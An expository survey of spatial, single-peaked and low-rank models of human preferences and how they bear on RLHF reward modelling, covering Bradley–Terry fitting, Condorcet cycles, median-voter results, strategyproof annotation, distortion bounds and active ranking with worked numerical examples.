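# Low-dimensional models of human preferences in learning from feedback: spatial, single-peaked and low-rank assumptions

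## What it means to describe preferences with a few numbers

Low-dimensional models of human preferences are statistical models that describe each person, and each option a person might choose, with a short list of numbers. For example, a model might describe a voter by their position between left and right, or a reader by the length of answer they prefer. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have worked with such models since the 1920s. Researchers who train AI systems on human judgments later adopted them to predict which of two answers a person would prefer without asking them.

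AI training needs predictions of this kind. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast the problem with an ordinary election, where every voter can rank a fixed list of candidates. A language model can write endlessly many answers to endlessly many prompts. Each evaluator sees a tiny sample of these answers and each answer reaches only a few evaluators, yet the training process also needs scores for answers that no one has judged. Many methods generalize from the existing judgments by assuming that the same few underlying features describe both people and options. Whether this assumption holds depends on the options as much as on the people. If answers differ in length, evaluators can all disagree about that one feature, but answers that differ in unrelated ways may not give them a common feature to disagree about.

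### From comparisons to one score

Developers usually train language models on human judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Developers use many of these pairwise comparisons to fit a reward model, a function r that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

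The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns scores into predictions:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Fitting means looking for the function r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write this as minimising a sum with one term for each comparison:

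log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A term is close to zero when the model scores the winner much higher than the loser. When the model scores the loser higher, the term grows roughly in proportion to the difference between the scores.

Neither formula has a variable for who made the choice. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats annotators as interchangeable and disagreements between them as noise around a common judgment.

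Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, that differ only in length. On a scale where 0 is the shortest, their lengths are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Three people have ideal lengths of 0.4, 1.8 and 3.6, and each prefers whichever response is closer to their ideal. Their rankings, best first, are ABCD, BCAD and DCBA. If each person judges all six pairs once, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0.17 for C, −0.17 for A and −0.53 for D. The pooled order is therefore BCAD, which matches the middle person's ranking and puts the favourite of the person at 3.6 last. A reader could not tell from the scores that the three people disagreed about length, because one person with a weak and erratic preference for B would have produced much the same numbers.

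### Ideal points

The wish for a length of 1.8 is an ideal point. An ideal-point model places people and options in the same space and assumes that each person prefers the options nearer to that person's own point. With person i at x(i) and option j at y(j), the score is

u(i, j) = −‖x(i) − y(j)‖²

where the double bars stand for distance. The space can be a line, as in the example, or have any number d of dimensions. A preference profile is the list of everyone's rankings of the same options. It is d-Euclidean if some placement of the people and options in d dimensions reproduces it exactly by ordinary distance. The profile in the example is 1-Euclidean, since length alone reproduces it.

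The spatial picture of preferences goes back to Hotelling (1929). *Stability in Competition* placed buyers evenly along a line, such as the main street of a town, and had each of them pay to carry purchases home, so that at equal prices everyone buys from the nearer of two shops. Position on the line could also stand for another quality, such as the sourness of cider, with the displeasure of drinking a cider sweeter or sourer than one likes replacing the cost of transport. Hotelling extended the argument to the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties, and to spaces of several dimensions. Downs (1957) developed the political side in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, which treated parties as teams that choose policies purely to win votes. The standard Downsian model, as described in Grofman's *Downs and Two Party Convergence* (2004), places those policies on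 a single left–right dimension.

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs arrived at the same geometry by starting with rankings and looking for a line that could produce them. If we mark the four responses on a strip of paper and fold it at 1.8, they lie along the doubled strip in the order B, C, A, D, at distances of 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.2 from the fold. Each person's ranking corresponds to a strip folded at a different place, and the analyst tries to unfold them all into one common line. Coombs called the technique unfolding, and de Leeuw (2005), in *Multidimensional Unfolding*, considers it perhaps the dominant model for scaling preference data.

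People waver between options that suit them about equally well. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), a framework for learning from people who disagree, allows for this by making the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two squared distances. Applying the logistic function to this gap gives a Bradley–Terry model in which each person has their own scores for the options. For the person at 1.8, the squared distances to B and C are 0.64 and 1.44, so the chance of choosing B over C is 69%. The squared distance to D is 4.84, so the chance of choosing B over D is above 98%.

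### Single-peaked rankings and majority cycles

An ideal-point model needs exact positions. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proposed a weaker condition, single-peakedness, for committees voting on a quantity. It needs only the order of the options. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line, called an axis, so that each person prefers b to a whenever b lies between a and that person's favourite. The condition does not restrict how people compare options on opposite sides of their favourite. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite tax rate is 20%, and who would cause surprise by ranking 70% second and 40% third. Equivalently, for any three options in the order a, b, c on the axis, nobody ranks b below both of the others.

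Some profiles fail this test on every axis. If three people rank responses A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB, each response comes last for somebody, so whichever one is in the middle of the line, someone ranks it below both neighbours. These rankings also form a Condorcet cycle, because two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever response the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. Theorists of majority choice care about single-peaked profiles because they never contain such a cycle. Elkind and colleagues show that two dimensions are enough to allow one, by placing these same three rankings in a plane with ordinary distances.

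Every 1-Euclidean profile is single-peaked. The options within any given distance of a person form an unbroken stretch of the line, so a person's ranking extends outward from their favourite without skipping any option.

The converse fails because some single-peaked profiles cannot come from distances on a line. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, state that a person on a line prefers the left of two options exactly when that person stands to the left of the midpoint between them. Suppose four people have the rankings BCAD, BCDA, CBAD and CBDA, a pattern that Elkind and colleagues also use. All four rankings are single-peaked on the axis ABCD, and together they include every combination of a preference between B and C with a preference between A and D. Each of the four combinations needs its own piece of the line, but the midpoint of B and C and the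 midpoint of A and D cut the line into at most three pieces, so no placement of the people and options can produce this profile.

For the original four responses, the distances rule out some rankings that the order ABCD alone allows. Four options have 24 possible rankings, of which eight are single-peaked on the axis ABCD. With lengths of 0, 1, 3 and 4, only six of the eight can occur. BCDA and CBAD are impossible because the midpoint between A and D and the midpoint between B and C are both 2.

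### Low-rank tables

Low-rank models start from a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each option. The model assumes that this table is the product of two thin tables, one holding K numbers per person and the other K numbers per option:

u(i, j) = w(i, 1)·v(j, 1) + … + w(i, K)·v(j, K)

Recommender systems made this idea familiar as matrix factorisation. A film service has a mostly empty table of viewers' ratings. It fits K numbers to each viewer and each film, then predicts each missing rating by multiplying the viewer's numbers by the film's corresponding numbers and adding the products. With a million viewers and ten thousand films, the table has ten billion cells, but a model with K = 10 describes it with about ten million numbers.

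A reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data, so it computes each response's K numbers from the text. It does this with K functions, called basis rewards, which are the same for everyone, and each person has their own weights on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems aligned with a changing public, fits the basis rewards and the annotators' weights jointly.

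Ideal-point models belong to this family, as a line of algebra shows. In one dimension,

−(x − y)² = 2xy − y² − x²

The term x² is the same for every option, so it never affects which option a person prefers. The remainder, 2xy − y², is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of two short lists, (2x, −1) for the person and (y, y²) for the option. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, use the general form of this expansion, which adds a term for the option alone to an inner product of person and option. An ideal-point model in d dimensions therefore needs at most d + 1 numbers per person and per option. The results for the four responses are as follows.

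| Person | Person's numbers | A (0, 0) | B (1, 1) | C (3, 9) | D (4, 16) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal length 0.4 | (0.8, −1) | 0 | −0.2 | −6.6 | −12.8 | ABCD |
| Ideal length 1.8 | (3.6, −1) | 0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −1.6 | BCAD |
| Ideal length 3.6 | (7.2, −1) | 0 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 | DCBA |

A low-rank model can also represent people who have no single ideal length. Someone with the numbers (−3.8, 1) gives the four responses scores of 0, −2.8, −2.4 and 0.8, which ranks them DACB. That person wants a short answer or a long one and dislikes anything in between. The experiments in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* allow for opposed tastes of this sort, since some people may put a negative weight on a dimension that others weight positively.

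Many models use a simpler rule, under which a person always wants more of a feature, or always less. An ideal point far beyond all the options leads to the same rule. Dividing 2xy − y² by 2x changes no ranking when x is positive, and it leaves y − y²/(2x), which approaches y as x grows. For these four responses, an ideal point of 3.6 is already far enough, because it gives the ranking DCBA, the same as for someone who always prefers longer responses. A fifth response of length 6 would distinguish the two people, since the person at 3.6 would rank it third, behind D and C, and the other person would rank it first.

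Swapping ideal points and directions can still cause problems when the positions must be estimated from data. *VIPSCAL* (2005), a method that fits ideal points and "more is better" directions together, ran into degenerate solutions, in which the fit looks good but the map is uninformative. The paper attributes this to the fact that, contrary to common belief, a direction cannot always replace a distant ideal point.

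The single pooled reward of ordinary RLHF is the extreme case of a low-rank model. It assigns each response one score for everyone, so every person's row in the table is identical. A rank-one table allows more variety, because people can share one scale but multiply it by different amounts. A negative multiplier would reverse a person's ranking.

### People, options and networks

Authors use "low-dimensional" of three different things, and a small number for one of them does not guarantee a small number for the others.

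A few numbers can describe how people differ. Chen and colleagues treat each person's ideal point as a weighted average of K prototypes shared by the whole population. Describing a new person then requires only a set of weights, which a modest number of comparisons may be enough to find. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this approach with political science and psychometrics, where researchers have long described varied populations by positions in a low-dimensional space.

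The phrase can also describe the options. Dai and Fleisig represent each prompt and response pair as a point with d coordinates, and a person's reward as a weighted sum of those coordinates. Here d is the number of features of a text that can matter to anyone. If everybody gave fifty features the same weights, responses would differ in fifty relevant respects, but people's preferences would be identical and one pooled reward would serve them all. In a linear model like this, people cannot differ in more ways than there are features, so people who weigh only two features can differ from each other in only two ways.

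Finally, it can describe directions inside a trained network. A network represents a text as an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers. Blair and colleagues suppose that, for a given topic, a few directions in the embedding carry the stance and values that people respond to, while the rest carry wording and style. In one example, they took a statement that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics, and compared it with a near copy that takes the opposite stance and with a statement that agrees in different words. The near copy scored as more similar under a standard embedding, at 0.87 against 0.82. Distance across the whole embedding can therefore predict people's choices poorly even where a few of its directions would predict them well. Those directions may also change with the topic, in which case a model needs only a few for any one topic but many to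 cover all topics.

In all of these uses, whether a few numbers are enough depends on the options people compare. Options have shared structure when they differ in features that many people judge by and that recur from one set of options to the next. Length meets both conditions in the example. All three people care about it, and answers to the next prompt will also vary in length, so an ideal length learned from the first prompt remains useful.

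Now suppose that the prompt asks for a baby name, and that A, B, C and D are names. One person had a close friend called B, and another disliked an uncle called C. A three-dimensional space can reproduce any set of rankings of four names, so a fitted map could match these people's rankings exactly. But their positions on the map would help little in predicting their rankings of four other names.

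## Theory: when a shared space gives a group a clear choice

### The middle person's favourite

When people judge options by one shared feature, majority voting gives a clear answer even though they disagree. Duncan Black proved that a group with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of members always has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. The winner is the median member's favourite.

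To see why, suppose the people are ordered by their favourites along the axis, and let c be the middle person's favourite. The middle person prefers c to any option a on its left. Everyone further right does too, because c is either their favourite or lies between a and their favourite. These people form a majority, so c beats a. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that c beats every option to its right.

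In the example with responses of length 0, 1, 3 and 4, the people with ideal lengths of 0.4, 1.8 and 3.6 favour A, B and D respectively, so B should win. It beats A two to one because the people at 1.8 and 3.6 prefer it, and it beats C and D by the same margin because the people at 0.4 and 1.8 prefer it.

The same argument can rank the remaining options. With B removed, the middle favourite is C, and with C also removed it is A, so the majority's full ranking is BCAD. Elkind and colleagues use this repeated removal to prove that the majority preferences of an odd-sized single-peaked group always form a ranking. In the example, BCAD is also the middle person's own ranking. The two rankings always match when people rank options by distance on a line, because the middle person is on the same side of the midpoint between any two options as most of the group. Single-peakedness alone does not guarantee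 a match. If three people have the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CBAD, the majority's ranking is again BCAD, which none of them holds.

A group of even size has two middle people. No option can beat either one's favourite, or anything between the two favourites, and all of these options tie with each other. Elkind and colleagues report that if the axis branches into a tree, there is still always an option that no other can beat, whereas a circle does not guarantee one. But the other options on a tree may form a cycle. With C at the centre and A, B and D on separate branches, three people could have the rankings CABD, CBDA and CDAB. C then beats every other option, but A beats B, B beats D and D beats A.

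Black's result needs no information about how strongly people feel, but it severely restricts how they can rank the options. A person's lowest-ranked option must be at one end of the axis, and their next-lowest must be at one end of what remains after removing the first. Each step has two possibilities until only one option is left, so a fixed axis allows 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings of m options.

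| Options | Possible rankings | Single-peaked on a fixed axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

If ten people ranked five options at random, the chance that all ten rankings would fit a given axis would be about two in a billion, so a group whose rankings do fit one almost certainly has something in common.

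### Honest reports and strategic annotators

A line also makes it possible to ask people what they want without giving them a reason to lie. Suppose a developer asks the three people for their ideal lengths and uses the average, 1.93. The person at 3.6 could claim an ideal of 8.6, which would raise the average to 3.6. If the developer uses the median instead, that person gains nothing by lying, because any claim above 1.8 leaves the median at 1.8 and a lower claim moves it further from 3.6.

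In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described all the rules of this kind. He considered rules that use only people's reported favourites, treat everyone alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. On a line, the rules among these that never reward a false report are exactly those that take the median of the n reports and n − 1 extra values, called phantom voters, which the designer fixes in advance. Splitting the phantom voters evenly between the two ends of the line gives the ordinary median, and putting them all at the low end selects the lowest report.

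Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, a voting rule without randomness either rewards some false reports or lets one fixed person decide. Elkind and colleagues show how restricting the rankings avoids this. Suppose the rule picks the Condorcet winner a, but one voter prefers b. The majority that prefers a to b does not include this voter, so nothing the voter reports can make b beat a. The argument assumes that a Condorcet winner still exists after the false report, which a shared axis guarantees as long as false reports must also fit the axis.

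*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to annotators who want to steer a model. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one example, there are two features and two annotators, who each care about a different feature. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators report honestly, a has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, the apparent totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so b is chosen. The first annotator's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

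The paper also proves that, with k annotators and no further assumptions, any method under which annotators never gain from a false report can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore return to medians by assuming that the developer can raise or lower the average level of any feature without changing the others, which in effect gives each feature its own line. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that performs best under the least favourable weights that fit the data. Under the assumption, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator.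 Real text often violates the assumption, since adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer. The method also needs the median weight to be close to the average weight to achieve high welfare, and it may not be if a few people care intensely about something that others ignore.

Another way to prevent exaggeration is to count only which side each person takes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and show that people have no reason to lie if a separate vote settles each choice the deployed system will face. Ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a rule of this kind when annotators choose without error and the system meets the same mix of queries as in training. The system then behaves as if it picked a random annotator for each query and followed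 that person's choice.

This applies to a model that samples answers according to the probabilities it has learned. If a developer trains the model to give only the highest-scoring answer, the rule becomes a Borda count, which ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to another. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that this can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

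Following random annotators can also waste almost all of the available welfare in the worst case, when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, where the losses were limited.

### Two dimensions

Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption splits a space of many features into separate lines. When people vote on whole options instead, adding just a second dimension can bring back cycles. For example, suppose three people are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Option A is a quarter of the way from person 1 to person 2, B is a quarter of the way from person 3 to person 1, and C is a quarter of the way from person 2 to person 3. The distances are as follows.

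| Person | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | ABC |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | CAB |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.75 | BCA |

These three rankings formed a Condorcet cycle in the previous section. All three people judge by the same two features and would agree on where the options sit on the map, but majority voting still gives no consistent ranking.

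Adding the centre of the triangle as a fourth option gives the group a winner. The centre is 0.58 from each person, so it beats A, B and C by two votes to one. However, the centre loses to the midpoint of any side, which is 0.5 from two of the people. If every point in the plane is available, every point loses to some other point.

In 1967, Charles Plott identified conditions under which no other point can defeat a given point in a majority vote. Suppose an odd number of people each prefer points closer to their own ideal. A point is undefeated if it is one person's ideal and the others can be paired so that the two ideals in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. If only one person's ideal is at the point, this condition is also necessary. For example, one person at a crossroads and four others to the north, south, east and west satisfy it. If the person to the east moves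 slightly north, the crossroads loses to some nearby point. On a line there are only two directions, so the middle person's ideal always meets the condition when no one else shares it.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if people judge by distance and no point is unbeaten, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. For example, the group in the triangle can start at the centre. The centre's mirror image in the line through persons 1 and 2 is exactly as far from these two people as the centre is. They therefore both prefer a point slightly closer to the line than the image to the centre, and they outvote person 3. The group then repeats the step with the line through persons 1 and 3, and then with the line through persons 2 and 3. After three votes, it is at a point about 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2 from persons 1, 2 and 3. A majority approved every step, but each person is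 at least twice as far from the outcome as from the starting point. In 1978, Norman Schofield extended the instability result to preferences that need not follow distance.

This result matters less in practice, partly because McKelvey's sequence requires someone who can propose any point and voters who do not look ahead. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that real legislatures prevent such sequences through their rules, for instance by settling one issue at a time. If the three people in the triangle vote first on horizontal position and then on vertical position, the voting stops where the two medians meet, at the midpoint of the bottom side. But this stability comes from the rule, since axes at a different angle would give a different outcome.

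McKelvey showed in 1986 that discarding "covered" options makes the outcomes much less chaotic. An option is covered if another option beats both it and everything it beats. The remaining options lie around the middle of the group, in a region that shrinks as people come closer to Plott's balance. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff instead raised the required majority. They found that if people's ideals are spread smoothly enough around a common centre, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average ideal.

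Reward training fits all the comparisons together rather than holding a sequence of votes, so nobody can lead it step by step to a distant point. But if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any scores for the three responses must contradict at least one of those majorities.

### Random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often such contradictions arise when no common features shape people's rankings. They begin with impartial culture, a standard assumption in the theory of voting. Each person independently draws a ranking at random, and every possible ranking is equally likely. For n responses and at least three annotators, the paper proves that

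P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound approaches one exponentially in the number of responses, and a large number of annotators is not necessary.

Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If n responses are divided into n/3 separate groups of three, the groups are independent under impartial culture, and the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). This is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding every cycle is lower, because the calculation ignores cycles that span several groups. Adding annotators has much less effect. Even with an unlimited number of them, the chance of a cycle among three given responses rises only from 5.6% to about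 8.8%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that impartial culture is unrealistic and extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a person builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. The exponential bound still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed limits. Within those limits, more and more responses must have nearly equal weights as the number of responses grows, and people order those almost at random.

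Neither assumption includes shared structure. In the Luce model, people can agree that some responses are generally better, but their departures from this common view follow no pattern. Learning that someone prefers a short answer to a long one does not help predict whether they prefer another short answer to another long one. If the same annotators ranked 300 responses by length alone, with single-peaked preferences, the chance of a cycle would be zero. The theorem therefore applies much better to options like the baby names, where each person has separate reasons for liking or disliking each one, than to options that differ along a common scale.

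The paper concludes that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. Its standard is strict, because a model's scores must agree with the majority on every pair of responses. 300 responses form about 4.5 million sets of three, and a cycle in any one of them counts as failure.

Even when a group's preferences contain a cycle, one response can beat all the others. The group then has a clear best choice, and the cycle affects only the order of the rest. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The centre of the triangle likewise beats A, B and C, which form a cycle.

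Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of random responses, n, grows, but far more slowly than cycles become common. With three annotators, the chance of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it. With many annotators, the rate approaches 1/n. Cycles have also occurred in real elections, but rarely.

When no response beats all the others, a model can vary its answers. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to win comparisons against any rival policy instead of maximising a score. Liu and colleagues prove that, with no ties and no penalty for moving away from the original model, this method gives a single response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner. For the three options in the triangle, it would choose A, B and C each a third of the time.

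### How much welfare a group can lose

Majority votes treat weak and strong preferences alike, so even a Condorcet winner may leave people less satisfied overall than another option would. Theorists measure this risk by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best possible result and the one a rule produces. When results are measured by dissatisfaction, distortion compares the total dissatisfaction with the chosen option to the lowest total for any option. A value of 1 means that the rule always chooses the best option.

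This ratio stays small when preferences depend on distance. Suppose half of a group prefers A to B, the other half prefers B, and the rule selects A. Those who prefer A might be halfway between the two options, at a distance of 1 from each, while those who prefer B might be at B, at a distance of 2 from A. The group's average distance is then 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, so the selected option is three times as far away on average as the other.

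This is the worst case when at least half of the people prefer A. We can match each person j who prefers B with a different person i who prefers A. Person i is at least as close to A as to B, so the distance between A and B is at most twice i's distance to B. Person j can reach A by way of B, so j's distance to A is at most j's distance to B plus twice i's distance to B. Adding i's distance to A, the pair's total distance to A is at most three times its total distance to B. The argument does not depend on the number of dimensions, so in any space a Condorcet winner's total distance from the group is at most three times that of the best option.

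A rule also has to choose an option when majority preferences form a cycle. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how theorists found the best possible guarantee for this general case. No rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3. Copeland's rule, which selects the option that wins the most majority contests, guarantees a ratio of at most 5, and a later rule called Plurality Matching lowers that to 3. These limits depend on how distance turns into dissatisfaction. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, as in the usual ideal-point score, the worst ratio for a Condorcet winner rises from 3 to about 5.8, but it still does not depend on the number of dimensions.

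Treating dissatisfaction as a distance is a substantive assumption about people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that it implies that if one person likes both x and y, and another person likes x, then the second person must like y reasonably well, because both options are close to the first person and therefore close to each other. This is plausible for two answers of similar length, but much less so for two baby names that one parent likes for unrelated reasons.

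Without distances, rankings alone give much weaker guarantees. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that when each person's utilities need only add up to one, the best possible distortion for a rule without randomness grows with the square of the number of options. Gölz and colleagues obtain better guarantees by using the randomness in people's choices. They let each person give every response any value between 0 and 1, and assume that the person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a response's score is its value times a number β.

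This number measures how consistently people choose the response they prefer. When it is small, people with mild preferences choose almost at random, so how often they choose each response shows how strong their preference is. When it is large, even people with a slight preference nearly always choose the response they prefer, so their choices look much like those of people with a strong preference.

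Suppose that β = 5 and that a fifth of the population values response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest of the population values A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses A, and the second group chooses against it 62% of the time. Across the population, A and every other response each win almost exactly half of their comparisons. A has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each other response, but a method that uses only one comparison per person cannot tell which response is A, however many people take part.

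Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when each person gives one comparison and there are many responses. For large β this is about β/2. Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. Pooled Bradley–Terry learning does worse. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, the distortion grows at least in proportion to β, and it is at most the square of the bound.

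| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest achievable distortion | Upper bound for pooled Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they do not measure how much welfare an actual system loses. The same calculation applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to votes from many users. Gölz and colleagues show that its top-ranked model could, in principle, be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

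Limiting how far a trained model may move from its earlier behaviour can make the loss from pooled learning grow exponentially with β. In the paper's example, most people like response c best, find response a slightly useful and consider response b worthless, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher fitted score than a. The original model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from making it common. This effectively leaves only a and b, and training favours b, which almost everybody considers worthless. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee here because it compares its answers with those of every policy that the limit allows.

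A model that knows something about its users can do better by giving different answers to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash learning guarantee to every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

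If knowing which group people belong to reveals nothing about their preferences, the worst-case bound stays the same. The bound improves when one mixture of responses gives the group's members nearly as much utility as each would get from their own favourite. If almost all members share a favourite that the model is allowed to give every time, the distortion approaches 1, even if they disagree completely about the other responses.

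## Theory: how few comparisons are enough when options share structure

Shared structure also reduces the number of questions a developer has to ask to learn someone's preferences. In the earlier example, responses A, B, C and D have lengths of 0, 1, 3 and 4. A person who prefers B to A must have an ideal length above 0.5, the midpoint of the two. If they also prefer C to A and B to C, their ideal is between 1.5 and 2. Everyone in that range has the ranking BCAD, so three answers determine all six comparisons. If the options were baby names, the same three answers would give no information about where D belongs.

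### Counting the possible rankings

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated how large this saving can be. In an ideal-point model, a comparison between two options shows which side of a boundary the person is on. On a line, the boundary is the midpoint between the options, and in a plane, it is the straight line halfway between them. In general, it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The boundaries for all the pairs divide the space into cells. Each cell corresponds to a different ranking, shared by everyone in it, so the number of cells is the number of possible rankings.

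For n options in d dimensions, with no special alignment among the options, the number of cells Q(n, d) follows a rule that Jamieson and Nowak take from Coombs:

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1)·Q(n − 1, d − 1)

The count starts from Q(1, d) = 1 and Q(n, 0) = 1. Adding the nth option creates n − 1 new boundaries, one with each earlier option. Each new boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the other boundaries cut it into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits an existing cell in two.

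Four options on a line can therefore have seven rankings. (The lengths 0, 1, 3 and 4 allow only six, because two of their midpoints coincide.) A plane allows 18 of the 24 rankings, and three dimensions allow all of them. With n options, every ranking is possible once the space has n − 1 dimensions, so the model saves no comparisons. When n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as n^(2d), far more slowly than the unrestricted n!.

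Each comparison can at best halve the number of rankings that remain possible, so identifying one ranking out of R takes at least log₂ R comparisons. This gives the following minimums.

| Options | Any ranking possible | Two dimensions | One dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 525 | 24 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 37 | 19 |

For 1,000 options in a plane, the rule gives about 125 billion rankings, which is where the figure of 37 answers comes from. The rougher estimate n^(2d) gives a trillion rankings, or about 40 answers.

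### Asking only the useful questions

On a line, a developer can reach the minimum number of questions by binary search, always asking about the middle one of the remaining midpoints. With two or more dimensions, a question that halves the possibilities may not exist. Some arrangements of the options require n − 1 questions for certain rankings, so Jamieson and Nowak study the average number instead.

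Their procedure assumes that the developer knows the position of every option, that the person always answers according to distance, and that every ranking the space allows is equally likely. It takes the options in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked. It asks the person about a pair only if the boundary between the two options passes through the region where the person's ideal point could still be. Otherwise, the earlier answers already imply the result.

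Most questions soon become unnecessary. After k options have been ranked, the region is so small that the chance of having to ask about any given new pair is at most proportional to d/k². The next option forms k such pairs, so it needs d/k questions on average, up to a constant factor. The 100th option therefore needs roughly a tenth as many questions as the 10th. Over all n options, the total is proportional to d·log n. In simulations with 100 options and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the procedure never used more than twice the theoretical minimum.

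Choosing the pairs at random loses nearly all of this advantage if the developer wants the exact ranking. The answers must include every boundary of the person's cell, and a random selection easily misses one. With 1,000 options in a plane, Jamieson and Nowak's bound implies that even a 50% chance of finding the exact ranking takes at least 353,000 of the 499,500 possible comparisons. An approximate ranking takes far fewer. If a developer correctly ranks m randomly chosen options, any ranking of the full set that fits those answers misorders, on average, a share of pairs proportional to only d/m².

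People also make mistakes. If their errors vary from one attempt to the next, the developer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help when a person would make the same mistake every time, so a second version of the procedure compares options i and j through a third option, k. If the person prefers i to k and k to j, this counts as a vote for i over j.

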